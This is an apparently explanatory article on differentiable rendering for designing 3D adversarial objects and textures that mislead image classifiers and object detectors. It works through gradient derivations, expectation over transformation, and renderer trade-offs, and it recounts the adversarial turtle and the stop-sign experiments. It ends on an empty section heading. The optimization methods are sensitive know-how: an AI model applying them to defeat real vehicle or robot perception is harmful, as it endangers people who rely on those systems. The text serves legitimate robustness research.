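# Differentiable rendering for synthesizing 3D adversarial objects and textures

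## How a 3D object becomes an adversarial image

An adversarial object is a 3D object, such as a toy, a car body or a shirt, whose surface or shape has been optimized so that a vision model makes errors on images of it. The designer works on a computer model of the object, usually with a differentiable renderer, a program that produces an image from a 3D scene and computes how each pixel would change if some property of the scene changed slightly. The designer can use these derivatives to improve a colour pattern or a shape in small steps before printing or painting the object.

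The idea comes from work on flat images. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that networks that generalize well still fail on some inputs that look just like ordinary ones. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described these inputs as ordinary examples with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", which a model then gets wrong with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples are very rare but lie close to almost every normal input. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed them to the networks' linear behaviour. If the output is close to a weighted sum of the inputs, thousands of tiny input changes, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output. The model's gradient gives that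 direction for every pixel at once.

### Goals, reach and knowledge

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can alter. For a classifier $g$ and an image $I$ with correct label $y$, an untargeted attack succeeds when $g(I) \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only when $g(I) = y'$, where $y'$ is a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand, which is usually much harder. An attack on an object detector, which draws labelled boxes around objects, can also succeed by making a box disappear.

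An attacker who edits pixels needs access to the image somewhere between the camera and the model. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out in *MeshAdv* that securing the camera is enough to block this. An adversarial object only has to be in front of the camera, but its designer does not control the distance, the angle or the light.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its training data, and "black-box" for one who knows little or nothing but may be able to send queries, with "grey-box" in between. Research on adversarial objects mostly needs a narrower distinction. Here, white-box means that the designer can compute the gradients of the victim model (the model that the object should mislead), and black-box means that the designer cannot. Few real attackers would have white-box access to a carmaker's detector,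 but the case is still worth studying, mainly because, as NIST notes, it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face. A designer without gradients can optimize the object against another model and hope that it also misleads the victim, an effect called transfer.

Xiao and colleagues treat a photorealistic renderer as a black box because they can run it but not differentiate it. A real camera on a street also produces images but can't be differentiated.

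### Following one pixel

Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Rendering*, write a renderer as a function of shape, material, camera and lighting parameters. The shape is usually a mesh, a surface described by vertices joined into triangles. The simplest material is a texture map, a flat image wrapped onto the mesh by giving each surface point a position in that image (its UV coordinates). Each pixel of the texture map is called a texel. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) lists further material maps for roughness, metallic character, surface normals and emitted light, which can make the same mesh look like leather, ceramic or chromium. Xiao and colleagues instead gave each triangle a single colour. They described the camera with four numbers (distance, azimuth, elevation and tilt) and the lighting as a few distant lamps plus uniform ambient light.

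*Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) reduces rendering to the two problems of finding what is visible in each pixel and computing its colour. To find what is visible, the renderer projects every triangle onto the image plane, finds those that cover the pixel and keeps the one nearest the camera. The result is a triangle's index, which is discrete and has no useful derivative, and this causes problems at the edges of objects.

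The colour is better behaved. The pixel's position inside its triangle yields three weights that add up to one, and the renderer uses them to blend whatever the three corners store, such as UV coordinates and normals (a normal is the direction in which the surface faces). The UV coordinates lead to a texel with colour $t$. In the model of Xiao and colleagues, who compute one normal $n$ for each triangle, the shading and the final colour are

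$$s = a + \sum_{k} l_k \max(d_k \cdot n,\, 0), \qquad c = t \circ s,$$

where $a$ is the ambient light, $l_k$ and $d_k$ are the colour and direction of lamp $k$, and $\circ$ multiplies red, green and blue separately.

Suppose the texel is (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), the ambient light is 0.3, and one white lamp of strength 0.7 shines at 60° to the normal. The cosine of 60° is 0.5, so the shading is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 and the pixel is (0.52, 0.26, 0.13). The derivative of the pixel with respect to the texel is the shading, 0.65, so raising the texel's red by 0.1 raises the pixel's red by 0.065. A texel cannot exceed 1, so no texture can make that pixel brighter than 0.65 under this light.

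When the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of texels. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) represents the image as $Mx + b$, where $x$ is the texture, $M$ contains the weight of each texel in each pixel, and $b$ is the background.

### The rendering equation

The lamp formula is a shortcut for a general law of light transport that James Kajiya and, independently, David Immel and colleagues introduced into computer graphics in 1986. The light that leaves a surface point $p$ in direction $\omega_o$ is

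$$L_o(p,\omega_o) = L_e(p,\omega_o) + \int_{\Omega} f_r(p,\omega_i,\omega_o)\, L_i(p,\omega_i)\,(\omega_i \cdot n)\, d\omega_i .$$

Here $L_e$ is light the surface emits, $L_i$ is light arriving from direction $\omega_i$, and the integral runs over the hemisphere $\Omega$ above the surface. The factor $\omega_i \cdot n$ accounts for slanting light spreading over a larger area. The function $f_r$ is the BRDF (bidirectional reflectance distribution function), which describes how much light from one direction the surface reflects into another.

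The equation is hard to solve because the light arriving at one point is light that left some other point. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, cut this loop by counting only light that travels from a source to the surface and straight on to the camera. Cast shadows disappear as a result. They also assume a perfectly matte surface, which reflects equally in all directions, so that the BRDF is a constant. Leaving out emission, the equation shrinks to

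$$L_o(p) = \frac{\rho(p)}{\pi}\int_{\Omega} L_i(\omega)\,(\omega \cdot n)\, d\omega .$$

The albedo $\rho$ is the fraction of light of each colour that the surface reflects diffusely, and it does not depend on the lighting. The $\pi$ normalizes the formula so that a surface with an albedo of 1 reflects exactly as much light as it receives. (Liu and colleagues leave it out, which only rescales the brightness.) The formula does not depend on the viewing direction, so a matte pattern, unlike glossy car paint, keeps its colours as the camera moves around it.

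In this version $L_i$ depends only on direction, so a renderer can store it in an environment map, which is an image of the light arriving at the object from every direction. Spherical harmonics, a set of smooth functions on the sphere, compress this map into a few coefficients. Liu and colleagues cite a result that the lowest-order harmonics reproduce matte shading to within about 1% of pixel intensity.

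### From the loss back to the scene

Let $\theta$ be the parameters that the designer may change, for example all the texels. The renderer $R$ turns them into an image, the victim model $g$ turns the image into a prediction, and a loss function $\ell$ turns the prediction into one number that is low when the attack works:

$$C(\theta) = \ell\big(g(R(\theta)),\, y'\big).$$

Targeted attacks commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y'$ as $\ell$. To keep the object looking normal, Xiao and colleagues add a weighted penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels or between the movements of neighbouring vertices.

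The chain rule splits the gradient at the image:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial \theta}.$$

Backpropagation through the victim model gives $\partial C/\partial I$, one number for each pixel and colour channel. This step requires white-box access, and attacks on flat images need only this gradient. The differentiable renderer gives $\partial I/\partial \theta$, and multiplying the two gives $\partial C/\partial \theta$. The designer then updates $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\, \partial C/\partial \theta$ with a small step size $\gamma$, renders again and repeats. Changing the shape adds a link to the chain, because moving the vertices $V$ tilts the triangles, which changes their normals $N$ and so their shading. Liu and colleagues therefore compute $\frac{\partial C}{\partial I}\frac{\partial I}{\partial N}\frac{\partial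 N}{\partial V}$.

Suppose the red channel of the earlier pixel, whose shading is 0.65, has $\partial C/\partial I = -2$, so that more red there helps the attack. This pixel contributes −2 × 0.65 = −1.3 to the gradient of the texel behind it, so raising the texel's red by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.013. But the same texel may also lie behind a neighbouring pixel where the model's gradient has the opposite sign, in which case the two contributions partly cancel.

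An attack through a renderer can only reach images that some setting of the scene parameters produces, whereas an attack on a flat image can set every pixel separately. As Xiao and colleagues note, pixels that share a shape, a texture and a light are no longer independent, which leaves a much smaller space to search. However, large changes made through a renderer can still look natural. Liu and colleagues compared pixel edits with changes to lighting and geometry, holding the largest single pixel change at about 0.82 in each case. The pixel edits produced unrealistic images, while the scene changes produced far more plausible ones.

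The designer is limited to images that the renderer could produce, which a real object could not always produce. The chain rule doesn't prevent a texel value from rising above 1 or one part of a mesh from passing through another, so designers have to clip colours and penalize bad shapes. The renderers used by Xiao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues also omit shadows and light bouncing between surfaces, which real objects cannot avoid.

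### One object for many views

An object optimized for a single camera position may fail from the next one. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, optimizes one object for its average effect over randomly sampled conditions. Let $x$ be the original texture, $x'$ the altered one, and let $t$ be a transformation drawn from a distribution $T$, such as "render the object from this angle, at this distance, under this light". The designer looks for

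$$\arg\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y' \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\big],$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to the target class, $d$ measures the visible difference between the altered and the original object in the rendered image, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference counts. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so each step samples fresh transformations and averages their gradients. The choice of $T$ is up to the designer, and it has a cost: Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally demands a larger, more visible change.

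### Measuring success

Athalye and colleagues call their main measure adversariality, the share of sampled views in which the model classifies the object as the designer's chosen wrong class, or $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[\mathbf{1}(g(t(x')) = y')]$. The measure is strict because it counts any other misclassification as a failure of the attack, such as a turtle classified as a jellyfish when the target was "rifle".

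Attack success rate is a looser measure because it is the share of attempts that reach whatever goal a paper sets. In their main test, Xiao and colleagues optimized each mesh for one fixed camera and light, and they kept only settings in which the classifiers had recognized the unaltered mesh every time. In another test, they optimized a mesh over several views and counted successes on 20 views that the optimization had not used. Both results are called attack success rates, but a high rate is much harder to achieve in the second test.

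Attacks on detectors are usually measured by the detector's AP@0.5, its average precision when a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) is at least 0.5. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width just passes. Average precision combines the fraction of predicted boxes that are correct with the fraction of real objects that the detector finds, across all confidence thresholds. The further AP@0.5 falls below its value for the same object without the pattern, the more effective the adversarial object is. The comparison is needed because a detector may also do badly on a plain grey car.

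### What researchers have chosen to change

Any scene parameter could serve as $\theta$, but most work has focused on surfaces. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang et al., 2025) surveys 28 works, of which 15 manipulate texture, 7 geometry, 5 pose, 2 illumination and 1 the sensors. It attributes the focus on texture to the field's origin in flat images. Convenience probably also contributes, since derivatives with respect to texture avoid the visibility problem and the result can be printed.

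The count is approximate. Only 24 of the 28 works are attacks, and the five figures add up to 30, so some papers appear under more than one heading. The attacks include two 2016 papers by Papernot and colleagues, although the survey dates the first adversarial uses of differentiable rendering to 2019, and the EOT paper is missing. Still, moving a few misplaced papers would not close the gap between texture (15) and lighting (2).

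The attacks also concentrate on two goals. Hull and colleagues found 18 that aim at misclassification, 17 at missed or faulty detections, and one each at motion and depth errors. They noted that many attacks target cars and that robotics had received little attention. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) begins to address robotics by optimizing the textures of objects within view of a robot arm, while *R-PGA* (2026) returns to vehicle camouflage with a scene model that has adjustable lighting.

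## How mesh renderers pass gradients back to an object

The chain rule requires the derivative $\partial I/\partial\theta$ from the renderer, and the quality of that derivative depends on what the designer wants to change. Almost any mesh renderer can supply a correct derivative for colours, where "correct" means only that the derivative matches the image the same program produces. A renderer without shadows can therefore give correct derivatives of an unrealistic image. For changes that move an outline, an ordinary renderer gives a derivative of zero, and the developers of differentiable renderers disagree about what should replace it.

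### Colour is the easy part

When the view and lighting are fixed, a pixel is a weighted sum of texels, and the weights depend on the texture lookup and the shading. A pixel's UV coordinates usually fall between texel centres, so the renderer blends the four nearest texels. If the position lies 30% of the way across the square between them and 20% of the way up, the blending weights are 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. With the shading of 0.65 from the earlier example, the derivative of the pixel with respect to the closest texel is 0.65 × 0.56, or about 0.36.

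When a surface is far away, one pixel may cover hundreds of texels, but a simple lookup reads only the four around the pixel's centre, so only those four receive a gradient. Graphics programs avoid this problem with mipmaps, which are progressively smaller copies of the texture, each made by averaging 2 × 2 blocks of the one before. A pixel on a distant surface reads from a small copy, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, spreads the pixel's gradient over all the texels that went into the average.

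*Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering*, the paper behind NVIDIA's renderer nvdiffrast, tests how much mipmaps matter. The researchers tried to recover the texture of a sphere from images taken at distances between 1.5 and 50 times its radius. The recovered texture reached an accuracy of 32.9 decibels with mipmaps and 25.6 without, even though they had tuned the learning rate for the version without. The squared error was therefore about five times as large without mipmaps. The test did not involve attacks, but using EOT over a wide range of distances creates the same conditions.

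Shading also varies smoothly with a lamp's brightness and direction, except for a kink where the lamp moves behind the plane of a triangle and the cosine term is clamped to zero. This kink does little harm to gradient descent.

### What goes wrong at an edge

If a pixel's centre lies 0.1 inside the edge of a triangle, an ordinary renderer gives the pixel the triangle's colour. Shifting the edge by 0.01 in either direction doesn't change that colour, so the derivative is zero. If the edge moves inward by slightly more than 0.1, the pixel switches to the background colour, and the derivative does not exist at the point of the switch. The same thing happens when one surface slides in front of another.

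The term "differentiable renderer" is slightly odd. *GenDR* (2022) notes that conventional renderers are already differentiable almost everywhere, though their gradients may not be meaningful, and that almost no "differentiable" renderer is differentiable everywhere. It defines a differentiable renderer as one whose image changes continuously and has a derivative almost everywhere.

One remedy is to replace the hard step with a gradual one. Let $d$ be the signed distance from the pixel to the edge (positive inside), and let $w$ be a width that the designer chooses. A sigmoid gives the coverage and its slope:

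$$D(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/w}}, \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial d} = \frac{D(1-D)}{w}.$$

For $d = w = 0.1$, the coverage is 0.73 and the slope is 0.73 × 0.27 / 0.1, or about 2 per unit. Moving the edge outward by 0.01 therefore raises the coverage by about 0.02. If the object's red value is 0.52, as in the earlier example, and the background's is 0.12, the pixel's red value rises by about 0.008. The designer now has a gradient, but the pixel is 27% background even though it lies well inside the outline of a solid object. Reducing the width to 0.01 brings the coverage back up to 0.99995 but lowers the slope to less than 0.005.

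Another remedy is to treat each pixel as collecting light over a small area, as a real camera's pixels do. Suppose an edge at position $e$ splits a pixel of width 1 into a part with the object's colour $a$ and a part with the background colour $b$. The pixel's value is $ae + b(1-e)$, and its derivative with respect to $e$ is $a - b$, which is 0.4 for the colours above. An ordinary renderer doesn't produce this derivative because it samples the colour at single points. Averaging over more points doesn't help, since each one contributes a derivative of zero.

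In two dimensions, with $f$ as the colour at each position inside the pixel, the full derivative has two terms:

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial \theta} = \int_{\text{pixel}} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\,dx \;+\; \int_{\text{edges}} (f_{\text{in}} - f_{\text{out}})\,(v\cdot n)\,d\ell .$$

The first integral covers smooth changes of colour. The second runs along the edges inside the pixel, where $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ are the colours on the two sides, $v$ is the speed at which the edge moves when $\theta$ changes, and $n$ is the direction out of the object. Changing a texture moves no edges, so $v$ and the second integral are zero. The second integral matters when the shape or pose changes, and the main renderers differ mostly in how they obtain it.

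### A normal image with a substitute gradient

*Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) changes only the backward pass. The renderer draws hard-edged triangles in the usual way, but computes gradients as if a pixel's colour changed gradually as a triangle's edge approached it.

For a pixel $j$ outside a triangle and the horizontal position $x_i$ of one of its corners, let $\delta^x$ be the distance that the corner would have to move before the edge reached the pixel's centre. Let $\delta^I$ be the change of colour at that moment, and $\delta^P$ the gradient of the loss at the pixel. The renderer uses

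$$\frac{\partial I_j}{\partial x_i} = \begin{cases} \delta^I/\delta^x & \text{if } \delta^P\,\delta^I < 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the corner has to move by 0.1 to bring the edge over the pixel, which would raise the pixel's red value from 0.12 to 0.52. The substitute slope is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. If the loss gradient at the pixel is −2, a brighter pixel helps the attack, and the corner receives a gradient of −2 × 4 = −8. If the loss gradient is +2, the pixel should become darker, but moving the edge over it would make it brighter, so the corner receives no gradient. When the pixel lies inside the triangle, moving the corner in either direction can uncover it, so the renderer adds the slopes for both directions. The renderer repeats the calculation for the corner's vertical position.

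These shape gradients are biased. The slope grows without limit as the pixel gets closer to the edge. At a distance of 0.01 it would be 40, whereas the slope of the sigmoid above never exceeds 2.5. *Modular Primitives* criticizes such gradients because they do not agree with the rendered image. The renderer also sends no gradient to hidden surfaces or to the depth of a triangle.

The renderer was still useful. Kato and colleagues used it to train a network to reconstruct objects by deforming a sphere with 642 vertices, with only silhouettes as a guide, and Xiao and colleagues used it to make their adversarial meshes. It likely worked because the designer redraws the object with the ordinary hard-edged method after every step, so a poor gradient wastes steps but doesn't make a failed attack look successful.

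The choice of renderer also affects how far others can trust a result. Xiao and colleagues complained that when researchers write their own renderer, as *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* did, it is hard to tell whether a vulnerability comes from the object or the renderer, so they preferred existing software. But that software draws hard edges as jagged, and a classifier might react to the jaggedness too.

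The gradients for texture and lighting are correct because they have no edge term. The lighting has an ambient term and one directional light, without cast shadows, gloss or light that bounces between surfaces. Each triangle has its own small block of texels instead of sharing one texture map with the whole mesh. The renderer needed little enough computation that Xiao and colleagues could run five rounds of 1,000 optimization steps for each attack.

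### Blurring the triangles

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, argued that a mismatch between the image and its gradients can make optimization unpredictable, so they changed the image itself. Every triangle contributes to every pixel, with a weight that depends on how close the triangle is to the pixel and how near it is to the camera. The coverage of pixel $i$ by triangle $j$ is

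$$D_j^i = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\delta_j^i\,\frac{d^2(i,j)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\delta_j^i$ is +1 inside the triangle and −1 outside, $d$ is the distance to the nearest edge, and $\sigma$ sets the blur.

Because the distance is squared, the slope differs from that of the simple sigmoid. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a pixel 0.1 inside the edge again has a coverage of 0.73, but the slope there is nearly 4. The slope falls to zero exactly on the edge. The default $\sigma$ is 0.0001, which confines useful gradients to a band a few hundredths wide.

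The renderer then blends the colours $C_j$ of the triangles and a background colour, using the weights

$$w_j^i = \frac{D_j^i\, e^{z_j^i/\gamma}}{\sum_k D_k^i\, e^{z_k^i/\gamma} + e^{\epsilon/\gamma}} .$$

Here $z$ is the inverse depth, which is larger for nearer surfaces, $\gamma$ sets how strongly the blend favours the nearest surface, and $\epsilon$ lets the background show through. Suppose two triangles fully cover a pixel and their inverse depths differ by 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.01$, and ignoring the background, the front triangle supplies 73% of the colour and the hidden one 27%. Because the hidden triangle affects the image, it receives a gradient, and so do the depths of both triangles. With the default $\gamma$ of 0.0001, the ratio between the two weights is $e^{100}$, so the hidden triangle's colour contribution and gradient practically disappear.

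The gradients are therefore correct for the blurred image but biased for the sharp one. Liu and colleagues wanted hidden triangles to receive gradients because an object may need to turn a long way before it matches a target image. *Modular Primitives* instead holds that a triangle with no effect on the image should get a gradient of zero. The NVIDIA team also repeated a test from the Soft Rasterizer paper of finding a coloured cube's orientation from a single image. The blurred renderer's best average error had been 63.57°. Ordinary rendering with random noise added to the pose during optimization reduced it to 48.62°, and a search tailored to the cube's symmetries reduced it to 2.61°. The task therefore did not require blur, and the search strategy affected the error far more than the renderer did.

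The blur has a further disadvantage for adversarial objects because the victim model receives blurred images during optimization and sharp ones afterwards, so the designer may be exploiting the model's response to soft edges. Long-range gradients are also less useful here than for finding an unknown pose, since adversarial shape changes are usually small.

Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D*, turned this approach into a general library. Their renderer saves time by first ruling out triangles for whole tiles of the image, then using only the $K$ nearest triangles at each pixel. This limit also cuts off the gradient to anything behind the $K$th surface. The library separates finding the triangles from colouring them, so a designer can replace the lighting or the blending with a few lines of PyTorch code. It offers both soft blending and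 hard assignment to the nearest triangle. Hard assignment is enough if only the texture will change. The built-in shading covers standard local lighting, including Phong shading, but not light that bounces between surfaces.

### Smoothing only the silhouettes

nvdiffrast keeps the surfaces sharp until the last step. NVIDIA describes four operations, and each of them passes gradients backward.

The first two, rasterization and interpolation, are the usual steps of finding the visible triangle and blending the values $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$ stored at its corners:

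$$A = uA_0 + vA_1 + (1-u-v)A_2 .$$

The weights $u$ and $v$ change smoothly when a corner moves, so they have gradients. As they change, the UV coordinates at a fixed pixel shift, and the pixel samples a different part of the texture. This part of the shape gradient is exact. The third operation is the texture lookup with mipmaps.

Antialiasing, the final operation, supplies the edge term. The renderer finds neighbouring pixels that belong to different triangles, checks whether a silhouette edge passes between their centres and, if so, mixes the two colours according to where the edge crosses. For example, pixel A shows the object (red 0.52), pixel B shows the background (red 0.12), and their centres are one pixel width apart. If the edge crosses 0.7 of the way from A to B, it is 0.2 past the midpoint, so B's colour becomes 20% A's and 80% its own, giving a red of 0.2. Moving the edge another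 0.1 towards B raises B's red to 0.24. The slope is 0.4 per pixel width, the same as the exact value for a pixel with an area.

The agreement is exact only for vertical and horizontal edges that extend past the pixel. For a long diagonal edge halfway between the two centres, the estimated coverage is off by an eighth of a pixel. A larger problem is that the renderer can find an edge only if its triangle is visible at some pixel centre. On a very fine mesh it misses some edges, and the pixels along those edges give no shape gradient.

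*Modular Primitives* tested how serious this problem is by recovering the corners and colours of a cube from tiny images. At 4 × 4 pixels, where the average triangle covered about half a pixel, the optimization still found the right shape, but at 2 × 2 it failed. The averaged results exclude runs in which the mesh folded through itself beyond repair, which happened in about a quarter of the runs at 4 × 4. NVIDIA advises users with noisy shape gradients to render at a higher resolution and scale the image down.

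nvdiffrast contains no lamps or materials at all. The designer writes the shading as ordinary differentiable code and gets gradients for whatever it includes. In one demonstration, 18 lines of code added mirror reflections of an environment map and a glossy highlight, and the optimization recovered both the map and the highlight's parameters. OpenDR, a differentiable renderer from 2014, had treated highlights as if they stuck to the surface, which gave wrong gradients for moving glossy objects. But nvdiffrast shades each surface point separately, so light bouncing from one surface to another is out of its reach.

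The main attraction of nvdiffrast is speed. In NVIDIA's own 2020 timings for one 1024 × 1024 image and its gradients, it took 2.6 milliseconds on a mesh of about 11,000 triangles, while PyTorch3D took 54 and Soft Rasterizer 153. On about 308,000 triangles, the times were 4.1, 439 and 4,857 milliseconds. PyTorch3D and Soft Rasterizer also computed simple shading, but that can't explain a gap this large. An EOT run with 10,000 steps and ten views per step needs 100,000 images. For the smaller mesh, rendering them takes about four minutes with nvdiffrast, an hour and a half with PyTorch3D and more than four hours with Soft Rasterizer, plus the time to run the victim model.

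Since version 0.3.0, the software has been able to find visible triangles with general GPU code and no longer depends on OpenGL, a graphics interface that is awkward to install on some Linux systems. A 2026 installation recipe from the Linux distribution Gentoo builds version 0.4.0 and describes the licence as non-commercial.

Attacks on textures need only part of this machinery. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, optimized the textures of objects that a robot arm handles in the physics simulator MuJoCo, which gives no gradients for appearance. They let MuJoCo draw the whole scene and drew the target object a second time in nvdiffrast, with the same pose, camera, ambient light and diffuse light. They combined the two images as

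$$O = m \odot x_{\text{object}} + (1-m) \odot x_{\text{scene}},$$

where $m$ is a mask from MuJoCo that is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The mask does not depend on the texture, so the hard edges cause no trouble. This is a neat solution as long as the two renderers agree about colour. Gloss or reflected light that appears in only one of them would make the gradient wrong for the simulator's image.

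### Following light paths

All the renderers described so far compute the colour of a surface point without checking whether other objects in the scene block its light or reflect light onto it. A Monte Carlo ray tracer estimates the rendering equation by following random light paths from the camera into the scene. It can reproduce shadows, soft light from large lamps, gloss, and the red tint that a red car casts on the road. The resulting images are noisy, and halving the noise takes four times as many paths.

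Most texture and material gradients remain straightforward because they involve no moving edges. If light bounces off two painted surfaces, the pixel contains the product of their albedos, so it is no longer a weighted sum of texels but still varies smoothly with them. The victim model responds non-linearly to its input, so the average gradient over many noisy images differs slightly from the gradient for the clean image.

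When shapes move, the gradient again includes an edge term. This term now arises in more places than before, because the boundary of a cast shadow is also an edge and moves when the object or the lamp moves. Li and colleagues handled this in redner (2018) with edge sampling, which places extra samples directly on the edges. For the pixel with the two colours, an edge sample gives the difference between the two sides, 0.52 − 0.12 = 0.4, which is the term that ordinary samples miss.

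Loubet and colleagues (2019) instead changed the variables of the integral so that the samples move with the edge, a technique called reparameterization. In the one-dimensional pixel, a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 determines the sample's position. The first half of its range maps to the object's part of the pixel and the second half to the background. Samples from the first half therefore stay on the object as the edge moves and carry the weight $2e$, while those from the second half stay on the background and carry $2(1-e)$. The derivatives of their contributions with respect to $e$ are $2a$ and $-2b$, and since each half is equally likely, the average is $a - b$.

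In a real scene, the program first has to find the edges. According to *Modular Primitives*, Loubet and colleagues' method gives correct gradients only if four samples are enough to identify which surface is in front, and a setting that reduces the error in harder cases adds noise.

The research renderer Mitsuba used this technique in its second version. Mitsuba 3's *Release notes* record that version 3.5.0 replaced reparameterization with projective sampling, which uses ordinary light paths to help find points on the edges and samples there. The same release ended support for derivatives with respect to camera position. This affects searches for the worst viewpoint, but not EOT, which draws cameras at random.

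Gradients in such a complex program can be wrong without anyone noticing. Version 3.7.0 (August 2025) fixed several methods that had omitted terms from the smooth part of the shape derivative. Some geometry optimizations need these terms, so results for moving shapes from earlier releases may contain a bias unrelated to edges. Since version 3.9.0 (June 2026), a texture loaded from a JPEG or PNG file stays in 8-bit format and has no gradient unless the user requests another format. This change could break older attack code. The latest release in the notes is 3.9.1, from August 2026.

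These renderers are much slower than the others. In 2020, *Modular Primitives* gave a time of seconds or minutes per image for a full light simulation. At ten seconds each, the 100,000 images of the EOT example would take more than eleven days. Redner needed about 100 milliseconds for a simple scene at 640 × 480 pixels without indirect light, but leaving out indirect light removes much of the reason for using it. Mitsuba 3 has since become faster, with reported speedups of 1.2 to 2 times in version 3.6.0. Version 3.7.0 also let users reuse compiled code when only the viewpoint or a material value changes, as happens in an EOT loop.

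### Matching the renderer to the object

For a matte texture, a ray tracer's extra realism rarely justifies the extra computation during optimization. Many researchers optimize in a fast renderer and then test the result in a program that simulates more of the world. *RenderBender* gives examples that use Blender, Unity, Unreal Engine and the driving simulator CARLA, none of which provides gradients. Some designers of vehicle textures train a network to imitate such an engine. Radiance fields and Gaussian splats reduce the edge problem by representing the scene as semi-transparent matter.

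The case for a ray tracer is stronger when the attack depends on lighting effects such as shadows or reflections. A local renderer has no gradient for effects it leaves out, so the optimization cannot find attacks that rely on them.

| Renderer | Texture | Shape | Light | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural 3D Mesh Renderer | Suitable; correct gradients | Usable for small changes; biased at edges | Ambient light and one lamp only | Matte colour only |
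| Soft Rasterizer and PyTorch3D | Suitable, preferably with hard edges | Suitable for large changes; the blur needs tuning | Simple lamps, no bouncing light | Simple highlights |
| nvdiffrast | Best first choice; fast, with mipmaps | Suitable if triangles are not much smaller than pixels | Any local model that the designer writes | Suitable for gloss under local lighting |
| redner and Mitsuba 3 | Worth the cost if bouncing light matters | Suitable, including moving shadows; slow and noisy | Best choice | Best choice |

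## The 3D-printed turtle and baseball

The best-known adversarial object is a 3D-printed toy turtle that an image classifier usually labels as a rifle. Athalye and colleagues, most of them at MIT, made it in 2017, along with a baseball that the same classifier labels as an espresso more often than not. There was good reason at the time to doubt that such objects were possible, because adversarial images tended to stop fooling classifiers when the camera moved.

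### Early doubts

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) took digital images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and computed for each one roughly the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct class out of a network's five best guesses. They then cropped the perturbed image to the object and ran the network again. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct class for 78.4% of the original images, 0.5% of the perturbed images, and 78.0% of the perturbed images after cropping. Two other networks recovered almost as well.

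They explained this with a version of the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed. Let $w$ be the weights with which the network responds to small changes near an image $x$, let $\epsilon$ be the perturbation, and let $T$ be the crop. The score of the correct class is then roughly

$$w\cdot T(x) + w\cdot T(\epsilon).$$

Training images show objects at many positions and sizes, so cropping barely affects $w\cdot T(x)$. But the perturbation doesn't look like any object, and the network hasn't learned to respond to it the same way when it shifts or grows. The harmful part $w\cdot T(\epsilon)$ therefore shrinks, and the network predicts the correct class again.

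The test favored cropping because it used the smallest perturbation that fools the network, and a slight weakening is enough to undo such an attack. When Luo and colleagues instead fixed the perturbation at a strength that people could barely see, cropping restored 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. They also found that a perturbation had to be at least five times as large to survive the crop. An attacker who prepared for one particular crop still failed against a different one.

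In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested adversarial examples with real cameras. They photographed stop signs from a car, perturbed 100 of the images with three standard methods to make the detector YOLO miss the sign, and printed the results on A4 paper. The most effective method worked well at 0.5 metres, where YOLO found 29% of the perturbed signs and 65% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the perturbed signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack had no visible effect. However, YOLO already missed 72% of the clean signs at that distance, which left little room for the attack to reduce detection further.

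In one side experiment, Lu and colleagues found that an attack became stronger with distance. They used a one-step method to design perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier, printed 30 signs and again measured how often YOLO found them. At 0.5 metres it found 47% of the perturbed prints and 67% of the clean ones, and at 1.5 metres only 7% and 30%. They attributed this to the classifier attack's coarser patterns, which a camera can still resolve from further away. The sample is tiny (7% of 30 signs is two signs), but the result fits their narrower claim that each pattern works best at some particular distance, and not the idea that distance protects vision systems in general.

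Lu and colleagues also fixed printed posters to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the perturbed signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball, but only for two frames. They argued that a car could handle such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

None of the three attack methods was designed to make a pattern that still works when the view changes, so the experiments show only that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, not that robust ones can't exist. Lu and colleagues recognized this and asked whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

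The answer, the first version of the turtle paper, appeared in the same month, July 2017. By December, three of the four stop-sign researchers had changed their position. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported physical objects that fooled both YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, although the method needed large perturbations.

### Turning each view into a matrix

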